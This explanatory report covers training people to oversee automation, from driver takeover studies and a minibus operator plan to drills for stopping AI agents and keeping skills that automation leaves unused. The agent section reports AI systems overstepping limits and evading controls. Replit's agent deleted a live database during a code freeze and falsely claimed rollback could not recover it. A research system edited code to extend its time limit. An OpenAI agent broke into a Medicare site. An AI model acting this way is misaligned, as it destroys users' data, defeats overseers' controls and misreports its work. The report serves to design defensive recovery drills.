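The lessons alone saved drivers 0.85 seconds, in which a car travels about 28 metres at the road's speed limit of 120 kilometres an hour. The practice didn't make them any faster, but it did make takeovers feel less demanding, even compared with the lessons alone. The paper concludes that practice also improved lane position compared with both other groups, but its results show a significant difference only from the drivers without the lessons.

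Practice may be more useful than it appeared in this test. Every driver, including those with the least training, had already met a takeover request during a warm-up drive. If practice matters most for the first takeover, the warm-up may have given everyone much of its benefit. The car also announced every problem aloud, naming the roadworks or fog and the seconds remaining, so the test didn't measure how well drivers would notice a failure without a request.

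Before the takeover request, drivers who had taken the lessons spent more time looking at the road, and those who had also practised completed fewer sums than either other group. The faster reactions probably came partly from drivers monitoring a system that was supposed to free them from doing so. That may be wise, but someone who buys a Level 3 car to work on the way home might not keep it up. Wang and colleagues tested drivers only straight after the training, so they don't know how long any of the effects last.

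### Learning from mistakes

In error management training, trainees get only basic information and a task to explore. The instructor tells them that mistakes are a normal and useful part of learning, and when they make one, they first try to find the cause and fix it themselves. In most procedural training, the instructor instead shows the correct steps and stops trainees from going wrong.

A meta-analysis by Keith and Frese (2008) combined 24 studies of this method, with 2,183 participants. People trained this way performed on average 0.44 standard deviations better than people who had followed instructions designed to prevent errors, or had explored without encouragement to make errors. This means the average person trained this way did better than about 67% of the comparison group. The advantage was larger after training than during it, and it reached 0.80 standard deviations on tasks that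 differed in structure from the practised ones.

Much of this research taught people to use software, where a mistake costs a few minutes and people can think before they act. It is weaker evidence about a takeover that lasts six seconds. Still, the pattern matches the Dutch experiment, where pilots with varied practice took longer to identify some of the failures in training but did better in the test. A trainer who judged either method by how well the practice went might drop it. Three of those pilots also lost roll control at some point during practice, so they had already made the mistake the test was designed to provoke. (The difference between the groups remained significant when the researchers left those three out.)

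Aviation uses the same term slightly differently, to mean training people to handle errors once they occur. An interview study published by Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, identified eight components of such training. They include exposure to errors and the conditions that produce them, hands-on practice in solving the resulting problems, and skill in analysing one's own performance. The study recommends including these components in classroom, simulator and on-the-job training rather than teaching a separate course on errors.

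Letting trainees make mistakes is different from ordering them to delay their response, which flight instructors sometimes do so that trainees can feel an emergency develop. Some training experts object that this may teach pilots to suppress their reaction to an alert. An instructor can avoid the problem by flying the delayed response while the trainee watches.

### Choosing what to vary

A scenario plan should vary four things:

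- Timing: the failure may come after thirty seconds or after twenty minutes, with or without a request to take over.
- Cause: different faults should sometimes produce similar signs, so that trainees can't match each sign to one response.
- Workload: the same failure is harder to notice during a radio call.
- Misleading cues: a message may point to the wrong cause, or a warning may sound when nothing is wrong.

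The controls, the first steps of the response and the standard for success should stay the same from run to run. If the brake worked differently each time, trainees would spend the session learning how to use it. The Dutch experiment varied the wind and the side that failed, but kept the same aircraft and the same principle of uneven power.

Real takeovers are a good source of causes to rehearse in a simulator. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance systems about why they or the car had ended automated driving. Turning situations other than unprotected left turns came up 186 times, objects and events on or near the road 149 times, and failures that the driver saw or expected 138 times. Users often took over without being asked because they didn't like what the car was about to do, and training that rehearses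 only takeover requests leaves out these cases.

These numbers don't measure how common each cause is on the road. A program counted keywords that appeared close together in the interviews, so a talkative driver could raise a count. Nordhoff also recruited the drivers through online communities, and 91% were men. The interviews are more useful as a source of situations to practise in a simulator, such as harsh braking for no reason or jerky steering.

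### Six sessions for a bus operator

Suppose a town runs automated minibuses, each with an operator in the driver's seat. In this invented plan, each session lasts an hour, with six seven-minute runs and 18 minutes for discussion. The first five sessions are a week apart. Operators don't see the table.

| Session | What goes wrong | When | Workload | Misleading cues | Runs with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
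| 1 | The bus asks for a takeover at roadworks | At a time the instructor announces | Empty road | None | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | The bus follows old markings towards a barrier on the left or right | At any time, sometimes without a request | Empty road | None | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | As in session 2, or the bus brakes hard for nothing, or doesn't slow for a cyclist | At any time, in mixed order | Light traffic | None | 4 of 6 |
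| 4 | The same faults in new places | Often during a turn | Radio calls and passengers' questions | None | 3 of 6 |
| 5 | The same faults, or the bus drifts towards the kerb | Often during a radio call | As in session 4 | Messages that name the wrong cause, and false warnings | 3 of 6 |
| 6, a month later | New faults on a new route | After long quiet stretches | As in normal service | Sometimes | 2 of 6 |

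Session 1 is predictable because operators first need to learn where the controls are and what each step feels like. Every run in that session includes a failure, but the share then falls to a third. In the 13 runs where nothing fails, operators should leave the bus alone, and the instructor counts each takeover as a false alarm.

In one run in session 5, the bus is travelling at 25 kilometres an hour when the control room calls to ask about a delay. Ten seconds later the screen shows "obstacle ahead". The road is clear, but the bus has misidentified a tram rail as a lane marking and is drifting towards the kerb at 0.3 metres a second. The kerb is 1.2 metres away, so the operator has four seconds to take over, during which the bus travels about 28 metres. If the operator spends that time looking for the obstacle, the bus will hit the kerb.

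A good response is to stop talking, brake gently, take the wheel, switch off all the automation, straighten the bus and stop somewhere safe. The operator then calls the control room back and looks for the cause. The instructor records how long the operator took to act, whether any of the automation was still on, how far the bus strayed and how hard it braked. The instructor doesn't mark down an operator who stops the bus safely but then names the wrong sensor as the cause.

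The discussion should cover two of the six runs in some detail, including one in which the operator made a mistake and recovered, since trainees tend to remember only the mistake. Before showing the recording, the instructor asks what the operator noticed first and what they thought the bus was doing. They then use the recording to see when the drift began, and compare that with when the operator first noticed something to work out whether the operator had trouble noticing or acting. If time allows, the operator drives the run again with the drift on the other side. This way of debriefing is a judgement based on the order of the six steps, and the experiments above didn't compare it with others.

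The month's delay before session 6 follows a study of drivers proposed in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation* (Miller, 2022). Half the drivers would train only on routine situations, and half would also meet extreme ones, such as ice or a near-collision. A month later, all would face both practised and new situations. The paper has no results, but a bus company could use the same design on its own staff. If operators do well on the old faults and badly on the new ones, they have learned only the practised scenarios, and the next course should vary them more.

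### Expecting trouble

Trainees in a simulator expect something to fail, even if the instructor hides the timing. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* notes that pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest oddity during takeoff as an engine failure. They are usually right in the simulator, but on a real takeoff the same oddity could have many other causes. By one estimate, the newest large jet engines fail about once in 100,000 flying hours, more than any pilot flies in a career.

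Uneventful runs make trainees less likely to expect trouble, but can't remove the expectation, because a company won't pay for hundreds of hours in which nothing happens. People therefore probably react faster in a simulator than they would at work. A trainer can still use simulator reaction times to compare two groups who have equal reason to expect trouble, but shouldn't use them to decide how many seconds of warning a real driver needs.

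Simulators also produce less fear than real emergencies. The Dutch pilots rated their startle in the main test between about 2 and 3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, although some of them lost control of the aircraft. The research institute NLR and the airline KLM, working for the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, developed a simple technique for pilots to use when startled or surprised. They tried a training session on forty KLM pilots, using only the time and equipment an airline would have for regular refresher training.

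A simulator can reproduce only failures that somebody thought of. Its software also reflects its makers' understanding of the automation, and they may be wrong about how the real system behaves when two faults combine. An exercise based on what Boeing expected before the 737 MAX crashes would have left out the confusing alarms.

The bus company can partly make up for this by asking operators to report every takeover, including those they can't explain, and adding the strangest to the simulator each month. Someone who didn't help write the scenarios can also choose combinations of faults at random and see what the simulated bus does. If the simulator's makers can't say whether the real bus would behave the same way, the company should test this on a closed track before it trains anyone on that scenario.

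## Practising how to stop an AI agent and undo its work

When a bus operator takes the wheel and brakes, the bus stops. But a programmer who presses the stop button on an AI agent may find that it has already deleted records, that another task it started is still running, and that the agent's password still works.

### What carries on after the stop

A wrong recommendation does nothing until somebody acts on it, so a clerk can hold a bad draft and cause only a delay. An agent takes actions as it works. Some are easy to reverse, such as editing a file that has a saved earlier version, but others, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

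An agent can also run several tasks at once or queue actions. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which the coding agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. A person who stopped only the task on the screen could easily have missed the queued deletions.

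Agents log in to other systems with credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. A key usually belongs to an account rather than to one working session, so closing the agent's window doesn't cancel it. The agent may also have created a new key that nobody knows about.

The supervisor then needs to find out what the agent did. The agent's own summary may be wrong or incomplete, so the computer system's automatic log of commands is better evidence, provided the agent couldn't edit it.

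Telling an agent to stop may not be enough. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system that Sakana AI tested in 2024, which ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments ran past the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it. A reliable stop control has to be somewhere the agent can't change it.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which should let the supervisor refuse a bad action. But an agent can ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to the requests.

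Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most commands are harmless and a careful person might approve nearly as many, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment rather than on their own code. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

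This decline is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% figure. However, Anthropic did not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, which weakens the evidence because people who click quickly may also get through more requests. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone working on a live system.

An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and in August 2026 Anthropic made that check the default for most of its individual and team plans. The testers caught only six commands that the check let through, and 110 got past both. These are Anthropic's figures in support of its own product, and they omit how often the testers or the check refused safe commands in the experiment. Even so, a supervisor who relies on either one will sometimes have to clean up afterwards.

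People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic study, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

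Users who have approved everything in advance can no longer refuse individual actions, so they would have to interrupt more often even if they paid no more attention. More frequent interruptions therefore don't establish that experienced users watch the whole job instead of checking each step. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. For trainers, the two studies together suggest spending less time on permission requests and more on reading plans, recognising trouble and stopping the agent.

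### Steering, monitoring and auditing

Passi and Singh's report for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists tested coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs, and auditing its work afterwards.

Steering includes giving the agent instructions and limiting which files, tools and services it can reach. The scientists disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. Short instructions left the agent to guess the method, but writing long ones meant the scientists had already done much of the thinking. In one small test, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with long ones. Access limits are simpler in an emergency, because an agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete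 it.

Monitoring is hard because agents produce more information than people can follow, and their plans change as they work. To check an agent's work, one scientist relied on a graph of the movements of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs should alternate when the fly walks, so if the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. But the graph can still look plausible when every label is off by one frame, which can happen if an agent mixes up programming languages that number the first video frame 0 with those that number it 1.

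This is weaker evidence about live monitoring than it seems, because the team didn't watch the agents continuously and mostly examined their work after each run. Choosing a few telling signs in advance is still a good idea for a drill.

Audits, by contrast, allow plenty of time but involve too much reading. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A supervisor recovering from an incident has to search the log for specific entries, such as every command that deleted a record.

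Checking only the result can also mislead. One agent in the laboratory had to calculate the average speed of each fly and then average across the group. It used a single fly to represent all of them, and by luck its answer was close enough to pass. The scientists discovered this only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, cancel its credentials, inspect its records and require it to redo the work. Their fieldwork concerned flawed analyses rather than emergencies, so it doesn't show how well people do these things under pressure.

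### The Replit database

A failure from July 2025 makes a good basis for a drill. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests. Replit's agent deleted his live database during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

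The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, couldn't recover the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post from 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune he would now challenge a claim like that.

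Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The agent's explanation, that it had "panicked", is very weak evidence of why it acted. Passi and Singh warn that agents' explanations of their actions are often inaccurate or incomplete.

Lemkin also found that he couldn't enforce a code freeze, and The Register quotes him saying the agent broke another one within seconds. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving rollbacks and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases probably does more good than any training could, but many agents need some access to live data, so their supervisors still need to know what to do when something goes wrong.

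### The drill in order

1. Notice the sign of trouble, such as a command that touches a system outside the task.
2. Decide to stop. The supervisor doesn't need to know the cause, since a needless pause usually costs only a few minutes.
3. Stop the agent and everything it started, using controls outside the conversation with it.
4. Remove its access. Cancel every key it had or created, and check that none of them works.
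5. List what it changed, using the logs. Copy them somewhere safe first, because Replit's rollback, for one, also discards the conversation with the agent.
6. Restore what can be restored, and put back any genuine changes that the restoration wipes out.
7. Check the restoration against evidence the agent didn't produce.
8. Tell the people affected what happened, what remains uncertain and what they need to do.
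9. Decide whether to restart the agent, with what access, and who has to agree.

The steps overlap. The first warning to others should go out as soon as the agent has lost its access, because they may need to protect themselves before the repair is finished.

### One drill with times and pass marks

This invented drill uses a test copy of an online shop's system. The copy has 12,000 made-up customer records and a backup from 9:30, and nothing in it can reach the live system or a real customer. The trainee asks a coding agent to fix the form where customers enter their addresses. A script stands in for the agent so that every trainee faces the same events.

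At 10:00 the agent replaces 300 customer records with 300 invented ones. (Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had made a 4,000-record database of fictional people.) The agent also changes 40 other customers' email addresses, creates a new access key for itself and starts a separate task that emails five customers a minute. In its summary, it reports only that the form now works. If the trainee asks about the backup, it replies that nobody can restore the database. Six customers had entered genuine address changes between 9:30 and 10:00.

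The times in the table run from 10:00, when the first deletion appears in the activity log on the trainee's second screen.

| Step | What the trainee must do to pass | By minute |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Point to the deletion or to a missing customer | 3 |
| Decide | Announce the stop without waiting to find the cause | 4 |
| Stop | Halt both the agent and the email task | 5 |
| Remove access | Cancel both keys and show that neither works | 10 |
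| Warn | Tell the shop's manager what is known so far | 15 |
| List | Copy the logs, then find all the deleted, invented and changed records, the new key and every email | 30 |
| Restore | Load the 9:30 backup and re-enter the six genuine changes | 45 |
| Check | Show that only those six records differ from the backup | 55 |
| Tell | Write to everyone who received an email | 65 |
| Restart | Record a decision, limit the agent to the form's files and get a colleague's agreement | 70 |

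A trainee who stops everything at minute 5 will have to write to 25 customers. One who stops the agent but overlooks the email task until minute 30 will have to write to 150.

Counting records wouldn't show whether the damage had been undone, because there are 12,000 both before and after it. If the 40 wrong email addresses survived the restoration, a check of 20 random records would have only about a 6% chance of including one. A computer can compare every record with the backup in seconds, but the trainee still has to confirm from the log that the damage began after 9:30. Otherwise, the backup may contain it too.

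A trainee who leaves a key active, or who takes the agent's word that the data is lost and tells the manager so, should repeat the drill, however fast they were. The times are only starting points, so two or three experienced engineers should try the drill first, and the company can set its limits from their results.

Trainees also need versions in which their suspicions are wrong. In one, the task is to remove 300 duplicate records, so the deletion is correct. A trainee passes by pausing the agent, checking the request and letting it continue within five minutes. Loading the backup would undo correct work. In another, the backup file is damaged, and the agent is right that nobody can restore it.

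### Telling the people affected

Trainees may treat the warning as paperwork to finish once the system works again. A case from Australia in 2026 shows what can go wrong with it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had given an experimental agent a research question about government spending on medicines. The agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents released in parliament:

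- 19 June: the agent gets into the site.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of earlier training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
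- 15 September: they confirm that the weakness exists.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. Finding one incident among what the company called billions of runs may well take weeks, but the delay in reporting it is much harder to excuse. The weakness in the site remained for all that time because the agency didn't know about it. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

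The contents of the warning also needed correcting. The September email, quoted by Information Age, reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. The company's later statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among what the agent retrieved. Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, so it is better to mark what is still uncertain and send corrections than to wait.

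The database drill can include this problem by having the manager not answer the trainee's first message. The trainee then passes only by phoning, or reaching the deputy, before minute 15. Afterwards, the instructor reads the message and asks what the manager could do with it. The manager couldn't act on "We have experienced a data issue." A better message would be, "An agent changed customer records at 10:00 and may have emailed customers. We have stopped it. Please don't send any orders until we confirm the addresses."

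### Rehearsed outages

Software companies practised recovery long before they had AI agents. Google regularly runs Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in which staff deliberately cause failures or act as if a disaster has happened. Its engineers also role-play incidents in an exercise called Wheel of Misfortune. One person describes what the screens show, often based on a past outage. Another explains what they would do next, and the first describes the result.

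Role-play needs only a room and an hour, and it is a good way to practise deciding when to stop the agent and whom to tell. But people have to carry out the steps to discover problems such as an unreadable backup, out-of-date instructions or an engineer on duty who lacks permission to cancel a key. A team could therefore talk through the database incident first and work through it in the test copy a week later.

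These exercises are supported mostly by engineers' experience, and were designed for a somewhat different problem. An AI agent that has failed may confidently report that all is well, or that recovery is impossible, which a failed server doesn't do. Drills in supervising agents need to include such messages so that trainees can practise checking them against the log and the documentation.

### What a trial would measure

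There is little evidence for drills aimed specifically at agents. Anthropic's experiment measured whether people refused a dangerous command, and Passi and Singh observed how people examine agents' work. Neither study tested whether practice makes people better at stopping an agent or repairing the damage.

A company could find out by giving half its engineers a written checklist and the other half the same checklist with three drills. Both groups would then face an unannounced incident in a test copy after one month, and a different one after six. For each engineer, the company would record:

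- the time from the first wrong action to the stop, and how many more actions the agent took after it;
- whether any key still worked;
- the share of the agent's changes that the engineer found and correctly reversed;
- how many genuine changes the restoration wiped out;
- the time until the people affected had a usable warning;
- how often the engineer stopped an agent that was working correctly, and how long the work stood still.

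Suppose half the engineers given only a checklist leave a key active, and drills reduce that to one in five. A trial with about 40 engineers in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies can spare that many engineers, so several companies would probably have to run the same drills and pool their results.

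## Keeping skills that automation leaves unused

An engineer who passes the database drill in March may fail it in September, because engineers get no practice in cancelling keys or loading backups while the agent works correctly. Benefits clerks who approve good drafts all year also get little practice in deciding claims from the documents. Bainbridge expected such skills to fade, but fading is only one of three problems that can look the same to an observer.

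Two clerks who both decide claims badly when the system is down may need different training. One who could do it well five years ago but has lost the skill needs a refresher, while one who joined last year and never had the skill needs teaching from the beginning. Either may also believe they are good at the job because their results with the system are good, and so not ask for help.

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, distinguish three problems: skill decay, hindered learning and lack of awareness. Their paper is theoretical, and when they wrote it they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills. Several studies have appeared since, but the longest record comes from aviation.

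### What pilots keep and what they lose

In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Pilots who had learned to scan the instruments and work the controls well could still do so, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether years of flying with automation have a similar effect. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours each, flew a simulator with various systems switched off. The co-pilot, who worked for the experimenters, carried out orders but offered no advice.

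All 16 pilots had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director. Even so, their control of the aircraft was mostly intact. During the arrival, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with both systems off, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not significant.

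Pilots sometimes had more trouble with partial automation than with none. When they flew a missed approach by hand, breaking off the landing and climbing away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic throttle on, and 2 of 32 with both off. Practice should therefore include the partly automated states people may encounter, as well as fully manual work.

The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with thinking tasks. None of them still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, though all had trained in it. Fifteen could still tune a beacon, but while navigating this way, the group strayed from 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by nearly 4,700 feet on average. The pilots also had trouble recognising instrument faults after the experimenters secretly disabled the alerts.

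About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Mind-wandering during automated flight was associated with performance on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they follow closely what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the association could also arise because pilots who navigate badly find the automation harder to follow. The experimenters tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill any pilot had lost.

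### Advice on manual flying

US rules, as Casner and colleagues describe them, reflect the 1971 findings. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. These limits deal with pilots who stop flying, but the pilots in the simulator had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, mostly supervising automation.

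The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines and pilots on manual flying. Macnamara and colleagues report that it recommends using manual skills periodically, on most flights. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026), the FAA uses safety alerts and advisory circulars to tell pilots to maintain manual control of the flight path, stay mentally "in the loop" and keep checking whether the automation's outputs are reasonable.

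Going by the simulator results, flying by hand mainly exercises the skills that pilots lose least. The reasonableness checks may be more valuable, because a pilot who estimates when to start descending and then compares that estimate with the computer's answer practises the kind of thinking that fades. A clerk can do the same by estimating a claimant's weekly income before reading the draft.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

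In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures from a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, when the same 19 experienced doctors were using it for other patients.

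The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not randomize patients or periods, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant. Individually, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

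Both results may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI during a period when they normally had it, whereas the Norwegians had months to readjust after losing it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. Vaishya and Vaish describe detection as falling after doctors returned to unaided practice, but the Norwegian trial tested something closer to that and didn't find a fall. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

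Even a temporary loss of skill would be dangerous in an outage, because doctors would see their first patients before they had readjusted. But the decline reported in Poland is too uncertain for a hospital to assume that its own doctors have lost a fifth of their ability.

### Help that replaces practice

Newcomers have a different problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants. Some worked on the first problems with an AI assistant that gave full answers on request. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning, and all participants worked on three more problems alone.

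| Experiment | People recruited | Solved alone after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues' first experiment exaggerates the effect because it excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a test that weak participants with AI could pass by copying. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was not significant.

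In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the difference, though the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

The people with AI probably missed practice that helped the others, or were less willing to make an effort once the help had gone, since fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't erase a skill learned at school. Their pay didn't depend on their answers. The experimenters tested them immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

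A much longer chess experiment by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani trained more than 200 students for 12 weeks, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* explains that every student got an automatic alert when a position had a best move worth finding, but the alert didn't show the move. Students in one randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed it.

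Students without the button improved by 64%, and those with it by 30%. The difference persisted in tests weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that alone would have reduced their improvement from 64% to about 49%, so less practice may explain somewhat under half of the gap. The rest probably came from how they played. Asking for help harmed learning most on problems that were difficult but within a student's reach.

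### When AI help improved later work

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, got the opposite result with cover letters for job applications. In their first experiment, 2,238 people had a short lesson on five principles of clear writing. Some then practised with an AI tool that rewrote a letter to follow them, some practised alone and some didn't practise. In a test without AI, those who had used the tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone. They had put less effort into practising, yet their advantage was as large a day later.

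Another experiment, with 2,003 people, showed why. People who only looked at a letter the tool had rewritten learned from the good example and improved as much as those who practised with the tool.

People can learn how to write a letter by reading a short, well-organised one, but the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to solve it. Lira and colleagues doubt that their result extends to mathematics or programming. Practice without AI also differed between the experiments. In the fraction experiments, people saw the correct solution after each mistake, so they learned from practising. In the letter experiment, people who practised alone did no better a day later than people who hadn't practised, so those who used AI missed little useful practice. People were also rewarded for good work on the letter test, which may have kept them trying.

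The score mostly came from a language model that rated how well each letter followed the same five principles. Human readers saw a smaller benefit, preferring letters from the AI group in 54% of comparisons, against 50% for letters from people who had practised alone.

A clerk's job includes both kinds of task. A newcomer could learn to write a clear refusal by reading good AI drafts, but probably won't learn from them how to work out someone's income from three payslips and a letter.

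### Why people may not notice

People's results with a system are a poor guide to what they can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask for AI help only in the middle phase. Their scores were systematically higher while they used AI than afterwards. A manager who looks only at a clerk's ordinary output could likewise overestimate what the clerk can do without the system.

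However, people don't always overrate themselves. Lira and colleagues found that people who had practised with AI rated their writing about the same as those who had practised alone, although the AI group had improved more. The chess students knew that too much help was bad for them, yet their requests for help rose from about five a game in the first week to eleven in the last. So telling people about the risk isn't enough to change how they work.

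### Ways to stay in practice

Most importantly, newcomers should show that they can decide ordinary claims without the system before they start supervising it. Vaishya and Vaish want trainee surgeons to form their own diagnosis and plan before seeing the AI's recommendation, and then to explain any difference. The chess researchers suggest making learners wait thirty seconds for help or limiting how many times they can ask. An alert that reads only "check the income on this claim" would also leave the clerk something to work out.

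Experienced staff need regular work without the system. An office can schedule a morning for it, which is easy to organise but also easy to cancel when the queue is long. It can instead rotate clerks through a small team that processes claims by hand. Rotation protects the time better, but the team should get ordinary claims as well as the unusual ones the system can't handle, or clerks will practise only exceptions.

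A refresher should concentrate on the skills that have declined, using varied cases like those in simulator training. AI feedback can help after the trainee has attempted a case. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert used data on 52,000 online chess players and found that they played better after AI feedback on their failures and worse after feedback on their successes. Players preferred to ask about their successes, so the instructor should choose the cases for review.

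Testing people without the automation shows who needs which remedy. Vaishya and Vaish propose periodic "AI-off" assessments for surgeons, but their editorial isn't backed by a trial. The office should keep each clerk's first unaided score so that it can later tell whether a clerk has lost a skill or never had it. These remedies are sensible, but the experiments didn't follow working supervisors for years to see which ones prevent decline.

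### Setting a refresher interval

To set an interval, the office needs a starting score, at least one later score from people who haven't practised in between, and a floor below which it won't let anyone work unaided. Suppose clerks decide 90% of test claims correctly straight after training and 80% three months later, and the floor is 75%. The answer depends on the shape of the decline, with *t* in months:

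| Assumed decline | Score (%) | Reaches 75% after |
|---|---|---|
| Slow at first, then faster | 90 − (10/9)*t*² | 3.7 months |
| Same number of points each month | 90 − (10/3)*t* | 4.5 months |
| Same proportion each month | 90 × (8/9)^(*t*/3) | 4.6 months |
| Levels off at 70% | 70 + 20 × (1/2)^(*t*/3) | 6.0 months |
| Slows steadily (a power curve) | 90 × (1 + *t*)^(−0.085) | 7.5 months |
| Levels off at 76% | 76 + 14 × (2/7)^(*t*/3) | Never |

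All six curves pass through both measurements, so the data can't show which is right. The power curve's answer also changes from 7.5 months to about 13 if the office counts time in weeks.

A third test at six months would help distinguish the straight line, which predicts 70% by then, from the power curve, which predicts 76%. It should use clerks who were not tested at three months, because taking a test is also practice. These clerks should have no refresher before the test, so the office needs someone to check any unaided work they do until then.

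The measurements are also uncertain. If one clerk takes 50 test claims each time, the 95% confidence interval for a measured fall of 10 points runs from a rise of about 4 points to a fall of about 24. With 40 clerks, it narrows to a fall of 8 to 12 points, before allowing for differences between clerks. So it makes sense to set one practice interval for the whole group and give extra practice to anyone who fails a test.

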